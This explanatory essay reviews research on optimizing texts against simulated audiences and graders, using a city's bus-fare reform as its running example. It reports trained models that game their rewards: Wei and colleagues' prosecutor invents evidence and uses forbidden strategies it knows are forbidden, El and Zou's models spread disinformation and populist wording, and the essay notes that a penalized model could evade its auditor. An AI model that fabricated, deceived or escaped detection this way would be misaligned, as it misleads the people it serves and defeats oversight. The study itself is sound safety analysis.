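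True quality can also fall without unfamiliar texts if the errors are occasionally very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compared light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, with heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values more often. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, selecting for ever higher scores keeps improving true quality. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest scores come mostly from error, and expected true quality returns to that of a random choice. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case in which quality rises to a plateau.

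The actual reward models in these studies mostly behaved well. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from the models they examined looked light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues studied 13 reward models on five kinds of task, including maths and following instructions, with 32 candidate answers per question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Selecting programs with one 7-billion-parameter model cut the share that were correct by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random.

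Wording effects on simulated approval could have a heavier tail. In human surveys, a few rewordings, such as "assistance to the poor" for "welfare", have far larger effects than the rest. If simulated respondents show the same pattern, a longer search would more often select a reform because its text happened to include such a phrase. The city couldn't detect this problem from the simulator's average accuracy, because the search selects the texts with the highest scores. With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1 percent of possible texts.

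The amount of human feedback behind a scorer also limits how much search is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the earlier experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the search effort, equal to *d*² in the earlier formula. By this rule, 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 40 percent, and the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles choosing among normally distributed options with noisy feedback, much as in the bus example.

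The parallel suggests that a city should decide how long to search based on how much evidence it has about real people's reactions to policy texts. Adding simulated residents wouldn't provide new comparisons, because they all come from the same model. But the analogy has not been tested on approval of public policy, and Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so their law still needs testing with real preferences.

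## What optimizing against simulated audiences and graders has produced

The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments scored answers to general questions. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) came closer to optimizing for simulated approval by training language models on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social-media users. The models could change their messages but not the products, candidates or events they were writing about.

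### Messages tuned to twenty simulated people

The writing model had three tasks, each based on a fixed source text. It wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign statement from the biography of a candidate for Congress, and a social-media post from a news article. The instructions asked for a persuasive message that stayed faithful to the source.

The audience was 20 personas played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. El and Zou took them from a set of short character biographies, some of which describe film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each persona read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. In the election task, the prompt told the personas that two candidates were running, although both messages came from the same candidate's biography.

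El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about each source text, and training makes the majority's choice more likely. This is best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 2, except that the model learns from the result. The text-feedback method also trains the model to predict each persona's thoughts about the two messages. A vote shows only which message won, whereas a written comment may mention the phrase that won it. For one source text, training minimises

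$$L_{\text{selection}} = -\log \pi_\theta(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)$$

$$L_{\text{feedback}} = L_{\text{selection}} - \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

where *a* is the source text, *m<sub>1</sub>* and *m<sub>2</sub>* are the two messages, *m*<sub>win</sub> is the one most personas chose, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is persona *i*'s comment. Each model went through its 1,024 training texts only once, so this was a light search compared with the thousands of drafts that a policy optimizer might try.

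The table gives results on 1,024 new source texts per task. A win rate of +4.87 means the trained model's message beat the untrained model's in 54.87 percent of comparisons. The other rows give the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, detected a problem, with the relative change in brackets.

| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
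|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins above 50% | | +0.08 | +0.52 | | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Election: wins above 50% | | +2.41 | +3.04 | | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Election: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Election: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
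| Social media: wins above 50% | | +5.44 | +7.51 | | +2.82 | +2.43 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

Trained models won more often in every task, and problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons. But the relative changes can mislead. The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation means about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained it, up from about 17. Populism was already common, so a rise of only 12.5 percent added about 34 statements.

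The paper's abstract also combines results from different models. It reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share from Llama with text feedback alongside increases of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. For Llama with text feedback, disinformation rose by 26.2 percent and populism by 8.5 percent.

"Disinformation" here means only numbers that GPT-4o identified as absent from the source text. For example, one article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. This definition excludes false claims without numbers and includes correct numbers from other sources.

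The populism measure comes closer to capturing a pure wording effect, because it detects charged phrases such as "the system is broken", which give no information about what a candidate would do. In one pair of statements, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions wrote about the radical left's assault on it.

### How much of the change came from the audience

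In the sales task, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by 57.1 percent, but its win rate hardly changed. This doesn't fit the idea that models become less honest as they become more successful. The increase was also only about five pitches in 1,024. Training a model on its own messages might produce more exaggerated claims regardless of which messages are used. El and Zou could have tested this by training another model on randomly chosen messages, but they report no such comparison.

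Llama's posts are the clearest exception to the overall pattern. They became more popular while the share with unsupported numbers fell from 7.78 percent to 6.64 and 5.53 percent. So posts can gain audience approval without using more unsupported numbers, at least when the model already uses many of them.

Some of this fall may be chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, and the untrained Llama model had unsupported numbers in 5.86 percent of its posts. The untrained model had learned from neither audience, so the difference of almost two points between its two rates evidently arose without any training. The standard deviations in the paper are smaller, but they come from running the detector three times and don't show how much the results would change if El and Zou trained the models again.

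The personas in the second audience had only a randomly drawn age, sex, education level, income level and urban or rural home. Trained models again won more often. Averaged over both models and both methods, populism rose by 19.3 percent and misrepresentation in sales by 18.0 percent, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 percent. The rise in populist phrasing is therefore the most reliable finding for politics, while the effect on disinformation depends on the simulated voters.

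All of these gains were measured in simulation, except in a test of one sales model on real people. They also don't show that a search would change wording rather than policy content if it could change either, because the candidate's biography was fixed and only the message could improve. If a campaign could also have changed the candidate's platform, the search might have found a more popular tax plan instead of more populist wording. The experiment shows that a model can learn to gain a few points from wording alone by training on the better of two drafts.

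### A prosecutor trained on a simulated juror

Reinforcement learning can push much harder. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used it to train models as prosecutors in 1,121 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and tested them on another 100. The cases date from 1674 to 1913. The prosecutor receives a numbered list of evidence and gives three speeches, and after each one a larger model, playing a juror, states the probability that the defendant is guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is the change in that probability:

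$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where *μ<sub>0</sub>* is the juror's belief at the start and *μ<sub>3</sub>* is the belief after the third speech. The evidence in a case is fixed, much like the terms of a bus reform, and the prosecutor can only choose what to mention and how to present it.

One version of the juror is stubborn and starts with a 10 percent belief in guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised this belief by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger Qwen3-8B raised it by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to an average of 96 percent, which leaves little room to distinguish strong cases from weak ones. Similarly, if an optimizer pushed simulated approval of every bus reform to 96 percent, the city couldn't use approval to choose between them.

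The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest, but after training the average number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a pre-1914 Old Bailey trial over a sailor's stolen clothes, a trained model cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The number of different misaligned strategies per game, such as distorting evidence or dictating the juror's conclusion, also rose by more than 25 percent.

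The juror had little reason to doubt these inventions because, according to its prompt, the prosecutor might leave evidence out but whatever the prosecutor revealed was always true. This makes fabrication more effective than it would be in a real court, where the defence could object. Simulated residents are in a similar position, though, if their only information about a bus reform is the optimizer's paragraph.

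The fabrication also spread to other tasks. Wei and colleagues tested the trained models in two roles that weren't part of the training, house seller and nutritionist. Qwen3-8B fabricated more than twice as many claims as it had before training. An optimizer trained to promote one reform might therefore also write less honestly about others.

### Honest arguments also raised the reward

To find out which strategies paid, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. They used a list of 42 persuasion strategies, of which they counted 31 as aligned and 11 as misaligned. In most of the conversations, the prompt told the prosecutor to use just one of the 42. Some cases have stronger evidence than others, and some combinations of model and prompt are more persuasive, so the researchers removed both differences before measuring the correlation:

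$$r_k = \text{Corr}(\tilde{x}_k, \tilde{y})$$

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* records whether strategy *k* appeared in a conversation, and *y* is the juror's final belief. The tilde on each variable means its typical level for that case and that combination of model and prompt has been subtracted.

Fabrication, distortion of evidence and dictating the juror's belief had some of the highest correlations. Logical appeals and several other honest strategies also had positive correlations. A policy optimizer with this kind of reward could therefore improve its text by explaining the reform better, but the reward would not favour a sound explanation over an invented fact that raised approval equally.

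These correlations don't prove that a strategy caused the shift in belief. The model that played the juror also decided which strategies a speech contained, and it may have been more likely to detect coercion in speeches that persuaded it. Some of the successful strategies may also work mainly on language models. In the stolen-clothes case, the trained prosecutor announced that the evidence had pushed the probability of guilt above 90 percent. A model that must reply with a probability may stay close to the number it has just read, whereas a person might resent being told what to conclude.

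Some of the fabrications were not deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues gave the models fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked whether the claims were true. Models further into training mistook more of the same claims for real evidence. They also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while playing the prosecutor. A city that asks its drafting model to check its own proposals may therefore get less reliable answers the longer it trains the model.

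### Which safeguards worked

Wei and colleagues tried to keep the prosecutor persuasive but honest. They listed permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on clean speeches before reinforcement learning, penalised forbidden strategies, and trained the model to recognise fabrications. The table gives results for the stubborn juror, with Qwen3-4B first and Qwen3-8B second.

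| Safeguard | Change in misaligned strategies per game | Result of further training or effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | −6.2%, −13.8% before reinforcement learning | Benefit faded during training |
| Rules, plus the model's own clean speeches | −19.2%, −27.2% before reinforcement learning | Benefit faded during training |
| Rules, plus clean speeches by GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1%, −16.4% before reinforcement learning | Benefit shrank but did not disappear |
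| Rules and a penalty | −56.7%, −55.3% after 200 steps | Belief shift rose by 27.3% and 26.0% |
| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini speeches and a penalty | −72.1%, −60.5% after 200 steps | Belief shift rose by 31.0% and 48.5% |
| Training to recognise fabrications | Almost the same as after training on belief alone | Nearly perfect recognition of fabrications |

Rules in the prompt failed because the reward still favoured breaking them. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a strategy was forbidden, but they used it anyway. Better recognition of fabrications also had little effect, because a model can still earn a reward for a claim it knows is false.

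The penalty changed the reward itself. With the formatting bonus left out, it became

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3 \sum_k x_k$$

where the sum covers the 11 misaligned strategies and *x<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the prosecutor used strategy *k* at all. A forbidden strategy now pays only if it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3. Because the stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, three forbidden strategies cancel the largest possible gain.

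However, the penalty for fabrication is the same whether a speech contains one invented fact or six, so adding more after the first doesn't increase it. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced fabrication and other distortions, although Wei and colleagues didn't test a penalty for each false claim.

The honesty safeguards also made the models somewhat less persuasive. Training on belief alone increased the shift by about 76 percent for Qwen3-4B and 132 percent for Qwen3-8B, compared with 31.0 and 48.5 percent for the best combination of safeguards. The comparison is rough because the starting prompts differed. Still, with that combination, the Qwen models balanced persuasion and honesty at a level comparable to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models.

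For a policy optimizer, the more serious gap is that the 31 permitted, or "aligned", strategies include framing, priming, time pressure and appeals to what the listener already believes. A text about half fares that opens with a grateful passenger and leaves the cost for the last sentence would incur no penalty. These safeguards limit false and coercive claims, but wording can usually be exploited without making such claims.

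### A slogan search with a correctness check

Dütting and colleagues include a check for false claims in their search for marketing text. In their clothing example, Himalaya, a fictional brand known for mountain gear, wants to sell jackets and trousers to fashion-conscious shoppers. One language model writes a slogan and a short product description. GPT-5.2 then plays a typical shopper and estimates the probability that a product from the line is stylish or merely practical, and durable or not. A program calculates which discounts would earn the brand the most from a shopper with those beliefs. Another language model checks the text for factual errors, which lower the text's score. The writing model receives the score and the reasons for it, then tries again.

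In separate searches, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 rewrote Patagonia's real text for a waterproof jacket, while the clothes stayed the same. The original text mentions boulders, trout fishing and a waterproofing standard. Claude's best version had the slogan "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." and described clean lines, brunch with friends and premium sustainable fabrics, but didn't mention waterproofing. GPT-5.2's best version kept the waterproofing and the recycled nylon but scored lower.

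According to the payoffs in the paper, the brand would earn the most from shoppers who believed everything in the line was stylish and durable, because they would buy every product at full price. (The paper's text gives "functional and durable" as the ideal belief, but in the model shoppers lose heavily when they buy practical clothes.) The brand itself estimates that only 35 percent of the products are stylish, so optimizing for profit will favour any text that makes shoppers overestimate that figure.

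The correctness check doesn't prevent this. Its instructions allow the writer to omit information and use subjective words such as "stylish", and the writer's prompt states that withholding information can help. A reform's text could pass the same check without mentioning its income limit or cost. The check blocks invented facts, which were the main problem in the courtroom experiment, but the writer can still choose which true facts shoppers see.

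Dütting and colleagues recalculated the discounts for every text to avoid the sensitivity to tiny errors that they had proved for searches over slogans alone. They illustrate its size with a court in which 33 percent of defendants are guilty. (As printed, the example has the guilty and innocent defendants the wrong way round, but the published results follow once they are swapped.) The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. After a recommendation to convict, the probability of guilt is

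$$\frac{0.33}{0.33 + 0.5 \times 0.67} \approx 0.496$$

This is just below one half, so the judge never convicts. If a phrase raises the judge's starting belief from 33 percent to one third, the result is exactly one half. In the model, ties go to the prosecutor, so the judge now follows every recommendation and convicts about two thirds of defendants. A simulator that was wrong by a third of a percentage point could therefore predict that the phrase has no effect when it actually decides the outcome.

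This search changes the discounts along with the text, so it comes closer than the others to changing both content and wording. But the reported score combines the two. Dütting and colleagues could have separated them by scoring the new text with the old discounts and the old text with the new ones, as in the crossing test for the bus reforms. Discounts are also a weak substitute for policy content, since they affect what shoppers pay and believe, but the search could not change the clothes themselves.

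In all three experiments, the search could change a description but not the thing described. In the traffic and social-media simulations by Yan, Huang and their colleagues, fares or recommendation rules could change, but their descriptions could not. Neither kind of experiment shows whether a policy optimizer that could do both would change the policy or its wording. Rewording is easier in one respect, because a new adjective costs the city nothing, while a larger discount has to fit into the $10 million budget.

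### How grading differs from answering a survey

A policy optimizer could also use one language model as a grader, asking it to rate the half-fare reform from 0 to 10 instead of asking a thousand personas whether they approve. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that all 14 models they tested were prone to giving incorrect maths solutions higher marks when only the presentation changed.

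That result is clearly an error, because a solution's correctness doesn't depend on its presentation. A simulated respondent has a different task, which is to give the answer that a real person would give, including any real reaction to presentation. If *G(c, d)* is a grader's score for the quality of a reform's content and *H(c, d)* is approval among real people, then the ideal grader and the ideal simulation satisfy

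$$G(c, d_2) - G(c, d_1) = 0$$

$$A(c, d_2) - A(c, d_1) = H(c, d_2) - H(c, d_1)$$

Suppose a warmer description of the half-fare reform raises a grader's score from 6 to 8 and simulated approval from 48 to 51 percent. If the warmer description adds no information about the reform, the higher score is a mistake. The rise in simulated approval may still be accurate, if the new wording would also raise approval among real residents by three points. The city can detect the grader's mistake by comparing the two descriptions, but it needs answers from real people to check the simulated respondents.

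This difference also limits what a prompt can fix. It makes sense to tell a grader to ignore tone and emphasis, but the same instruction might make simulated respondents less like real people, and the approval figure would then no longer predict survey results. The figure might still be useful to a city that wants to compare reforms rather than forecast opinion.

Studies of graders therefore provide only indirect evidence about simulated respondents. They show that presentation can influence a model even when its task is to find the correct answer to a question. The influence could well be larger for opinion questions, which have no correct answer to constrain the model, but marks for maths solutions don't measure its size there.

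Graders matter more directly when they serve as safeguards, like the correctness check in the slogan search and the model that looked for misaligned strategies in the courtroom. If a confident tone can raise marks, it may also help a false claim get past these checks. Training with a penalty for detected strategies adds to the risk, because the prosecutor can avoid the penalty by escaping detection as well as by being honest.

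Wei and colleagues tested this partly by having people review the auditing model's decisions on 30 conversations. The reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the decisions (kappa = 0.81), and the sample included conversations from models trained with the penalty, which suggests that the penalty achieved a real improvement. But the reviewers could see the auditing model's decisions, which may have influenced their own. The sample also included no conversations from models trained on belief alone, so the rise from one fabricated claim to more than six is based on the auditing model's count.

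### When one model family writes and answers

A grader may also favour text written in its own style. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that human readers considered equally good. After fine-tuning, models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more.

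The preference can extend to the writing of language models in general. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, scientific papers and films after reading descriptions written by people or by models. The models chose the option with the model-written description more often than human judges did. The human comparison matters because if people shared the preference, it might only mean that the models wrote better descriptions.

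Neither study used personas to simulate public opinion, but a similar preference among simulated respondents could affect the choice of a bus reform. Suppose a civil servant writes the text for the monthly cap and a language model writes the text for the half-fare reform. On content alone, simulated approval would be 55 percent for the cap and 48 percent for the half-fare reform. If a model's style raises approval by eight points, the half-fare reform wins, 56 percent to 55. If the same model writes both texts and both gain eight points, the cap wins, 63 percent to 56.

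The extra points would also change during a search, because each time the model rewrites a leading draft, it replaces more of the civil servant's sentences with its own. Approval could then rise from one round to the next even though the reform stayed the same and the text became no clearer to residents. Using the same model to write the drafts and play the personas would probably make this worse, since the text would move towards the style the personas favour most.

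El and Zou acknowledge that their simulated audience may have rewarded messages for matching its own style. Their main results can't be due to a model favouring its own writing, because Qwen and Llama wrote the messages and GPT-4o mini judged them. But all three models may have learned the same stylistic habits from similar text.

They also trained GPT-4o mini as the writer, so the same model wrote the text and simulated the audience. With the biographical personas, it gained 8.08 points in sales from rejection fine-tuning and 6.38 from text feedback, slightly more than Llama. On social media the changes were +1.66 and −1.00, less than either of the other models gained. OpenAI's system blocked training on the election task. These results are weak evidence about self-preference because they compare the trained model with its untrained version, which also wrote in GPT-4o mini's style, so any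 advantage the two versions shared would cancel out.

The other two experiments give some reason to think that self-preference doesn't fully explain the results. In the courtroom, the prosecutor, the juror and the auditing model were all from the Qwen family. When Wei and colleagues replaced the juror with a DeepSeek model, the safeguards showed a similar trade-off between persuasion and honesty. In the slogan search, GPT-5.2 played the shopper for both writers, and Claude's text still scored higher than GPT-5.2's own. Self-preference may still have raised the score of GPT-5.2's slogan, but in this one pair any such effect was too small to outweigh whatever else favored Claude's.

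## Whether gains in simulated approval carry over to people

A trained model can win over simulated shoppers, voters and jurors, but a city needs to know what its residents would think of the same texts. Transfer is the extent to which a gain in simulated approval also appears among real people. If *A* is simulated approval, *H* is real approval, and *x<sub>0</sub>* and *x<sub>1</sub>* are the texts before and after the search, the share of the gain that carries over is

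$$T = \frac{H(x_1) - H(x_0)}{A(x_1) - A(x_0)}$$

If simulated approval of the half-fare reform rises from 50 to 63 percent while real approval rises from 50 to 55, *T* is 5/13, or 38 percent. A negative value would mean that people liked the new text less than the original.

### Predicting the results of survey experiments

The best evidence for transfer comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments and compared the simulated answers across conditions. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. For studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, the correlation was 0.90, so memorization alone can't explain the match.

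The journal version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts, and prominent open-weight models also did well. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4's forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

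taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* (2026) reports that GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that human forecasters also overestimate effects. This twofold exaggeration is much smaller than the sixfold one in the framing experiment. If it were the same for every text, *T* would be 0.5 and the optimizer would still pick the right winner.

However, a model's predictions can have a high correlation with results across 70 experiments without the model being able to rank similar texts. Suppose every message about one topic works and every message about another fails. A model that can only distinguish the topics will get a high correlation overall, even if it can't tell the messages on either topic apart. A policy optimizer has to compare similar messages, so megastudies, which test many interventions with the same goal, are a closer match to its task. In 15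 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

Accuracy also falls in other settings. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 results and notes low correlations for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy across 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

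Simulations can also show effects that don't appear in people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues that covered 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, simulations reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that weren't significant among people. This is a serious problem for a search over wordings, because many rewordings probably don't change real opinion and the optimizer needs to identify them.

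### The human test of a trained sales model

El and Zou tested directly whether a gain from training on simulated people carried over to real people. They took the Llama model trained with text feedback on the sales task, showed people its descriptions of 49 products next to the untrained model's, and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. Twenty people judged the first 25 products and another twenty judged the other 24. After the researchers removed one person from each group for failing an attention check, 925 answers remained.

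People chose the trained model's description 520 times (56.2 percent). That is 6.2 points above an even split, close to the 5.93 points the same model gained with simulated shoppers.

The close match is partly luck. Even if all 925 answers were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about 53 to 59 percent. The answers weren't independent, though, because 19 people judged each pair of descriptions. If one pair happens to contain a much better description, all 19 may prefer it, and that tells us less about the model than 19 separate pairs would. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

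$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of answers per pair and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same pair. El and Zou's test assumes that ρ is zero, which gives a p-value of 0.00016. With a ρ of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.02, and with 0.2 it would be about 0.08. The result is therefore encouraging but less certain than it looks.

A forced choice also makes small preferences look large. Someone who finds two descriptions almost equally good still has to pick one, so 56 percent doesn't mean that 6 percent more people would buy the product. The city's survey asks whether residents approve of a single text, and the same improvement in writing might barely change their answers.

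El and Zou didn't test the campaign statements, the social-media posts or the Qwen models on people, and none of their tasks involved policy proposals. Participants also saw only the two descriptions, so they had no product page to check claims against. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented facts if they knew better. A resident who already knows about the half-fare reform's application form might likewise react badly to a text that calls it effortless.

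### Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects

A city without experimental results might check its simulator against an ordinary poll. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (Li and Ji, April 2026) tested whether such a check works, using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant was in a control group or received one of 11 interventions, such as information about the scientific consensus or a letter-writing exercise. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a tedious task that people could do to have trees planted.

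GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then answered as each participant. Li and Ji measured realism as the average distance between a person's real and simulated scores on 0-to-100 scales. They measured accuracy by comparing the simulated effect of each intervention in each country with the real one.

| | Typical error in a person's score | Typical error in an intervention's effect |
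|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regression models | 23.0 and 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models were almost as realistic as the regressions, but their errors in the effects were twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers. Still, someone who compared only the first column would have thought the two kinds of model were about equally good.

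The two errors can diverge because an effect is a difference between two averages:

$$\text{error in the effect} = \text{error with the new text} - \text{error with the old text}$$

If a simulator's approval estimates are ten points too high for both the old and new texts, the errors cancel out when the two are compared. A simulator that is two points too high for the new text and two points too low for the old one is much closer to people's actual approval of each text, but it overstates the effect of the rewording by four points. If the rewording really gains three points, the simulator would show a gain of seven.

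Li and Ji also chose prompts as a city might have to, by checking how well they reproduced the answers of people in the control group. The most realistic prompt, which included answers from six similar real people, made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude, the error for the tree-planting task rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the model reason about a person's values, beliefs and sense of duty before answering, improved the estimates in eight of the nine combinations. But it didn't consistently improve realism, so a city using this check could easily have rejected it.

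Across countries, the rank correlation between the two errors was only 0.10. Noise in the human data probably explains part of this. A typical country had about 80 people per condition. If their scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would put the measured effect about three points away from the true one on average. Even a perfect simulator would then appear to make errors unrelated to its realism. Noise is harder to use as an explanation for the prompt results, because all the prompts were compared with the same human data.

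The pattern recurred in two smaller climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries. But all three models are small and none is recent, and climate is only one topic. The results were better for opinions than for behaviour. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in an intervention's text, GPT-4o mini's estimates for belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, while its estimates for the tree-planting task followed no clear pattern. A policy optimizer that measures only approval relies on the opinion results.

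### Simulated people who give in to repetition

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, June 2026) compared people and simulations during a conversation, not only before and after it. GPT-5 argued against each participant's view of a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants rated their agreement after every message. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partway back.

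The researchers also built three kinds of simulated listener. The first was an ordinary language model with a prompt. The second was similar, but its prompt also described how beliefs about the topic are connected. In the third, a separate program stored those beliefs as probabilities. A language model broke each message into arguments, the program adjusted the probabilities based on the arguments' strength, and the language model wrote the reply.

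To see what would move these listeners, Moore and colleagues wrote a deliberately useless persuader that only repeats that the claim is true, or that it is false. The two prompt-based listeners moved further in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, by 0.076 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, repetition raised the ordinary listener's rating from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 left it almost unchanged at 0.03. The listener with stored beliefs moved less in response to repetition than to GPT-5.

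The choice of listener also changed which persuader looked best. Compared with five leading language models, the repeater ranked second of six with the ordinary listener, first with the listener that had the longer prompt, and last with the listener that stored beliefs. An optimizer using the listener with the longer prompt would have chosen the repeater, which offers no arguments.

The study assumes that people would resist the repeater, which is plausible for a single conversation, but it did not test this with real participants. The evidence that the third listener is more human-like is also limited, because it comes from one language model judging another. GPT-5.4 gave that listener's conversations 81.3 points out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for the ordinary listener.

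Compared with 76 real people on a single claim, the three simulated listeners had nearly equal prediction errors of 0.143, 0.145 and 0.145. Using another person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave a slightly higher error of 0.151. Simulators can therefore score about equally well on ordinary conversations and still react very differently to an unusual message.

### Accuracy on messages that a search has selected

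The same problem limits what the 0.85 correlation can show about an optimizer. Researchers wrote the messages in those 70 experiments to test ideas about people, and nobody had picked them from thousands of drafts for their high simulated approval from GPT-4.

Selection lowers the correlation even when the simulator has no special weakness, because the best-scoring messages have similar scores. If predicted and real effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the correlation within a selected group is

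$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where *u* is the spread of predictions in the group divided by their spread among all messages. For an *r* of 0.85, the correlation is 0.55 among the top 10 percent of messages and 0.45 among the top 1 percent. The simulator is much worse at ranking the finalists than at separating good messages from bad ones.

This alone wouldn't make the search fail. Under the same assumptions, the message with the highest predicted score out of 100 would have a real effect about 2.1 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect predictor. That could be enough for a city that only needed a good text.

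The greater danger is still the rare phrase that sharply raises simulated approval but has no effect on people. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains such a phrase. A check of the simulator on 50 ordinary drafts has a 60 percent chance of including no such draft, and would then miss the problem. A search through 1,000 drafts will include about ten, and one of them will probably be selected because the phrase raises its score. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that agreement on one set of cases can't rule out systematic errors on others.

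Few studies have directly tested whether gains in simulated approval carry over to people. In the environmental study by Doudkin and colleagues, most of the strategies that had done best on simulated people had no detectable effect on real ones. El and Zou's sales model did better, but its training used only the better of two drafts for each product. Neither result shows what would happen after a search through thousands of policy texts.

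### The Habermas Machine

The most encouraging case of selected political text is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system repeats the process using their criticisms.

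This is best-of-*n* selection by predicted approval, but it uses better information than a bus survey of invented personas would provide. The model predicts approval from each member's own written opinion, and it learned to do so from real people's ratings of similar statements.

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with more than 5,700 people in the UK. Group members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Outside raters also scored the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Members' positions moved closer together after mediation, but not when they only exchanged opinions. The main findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

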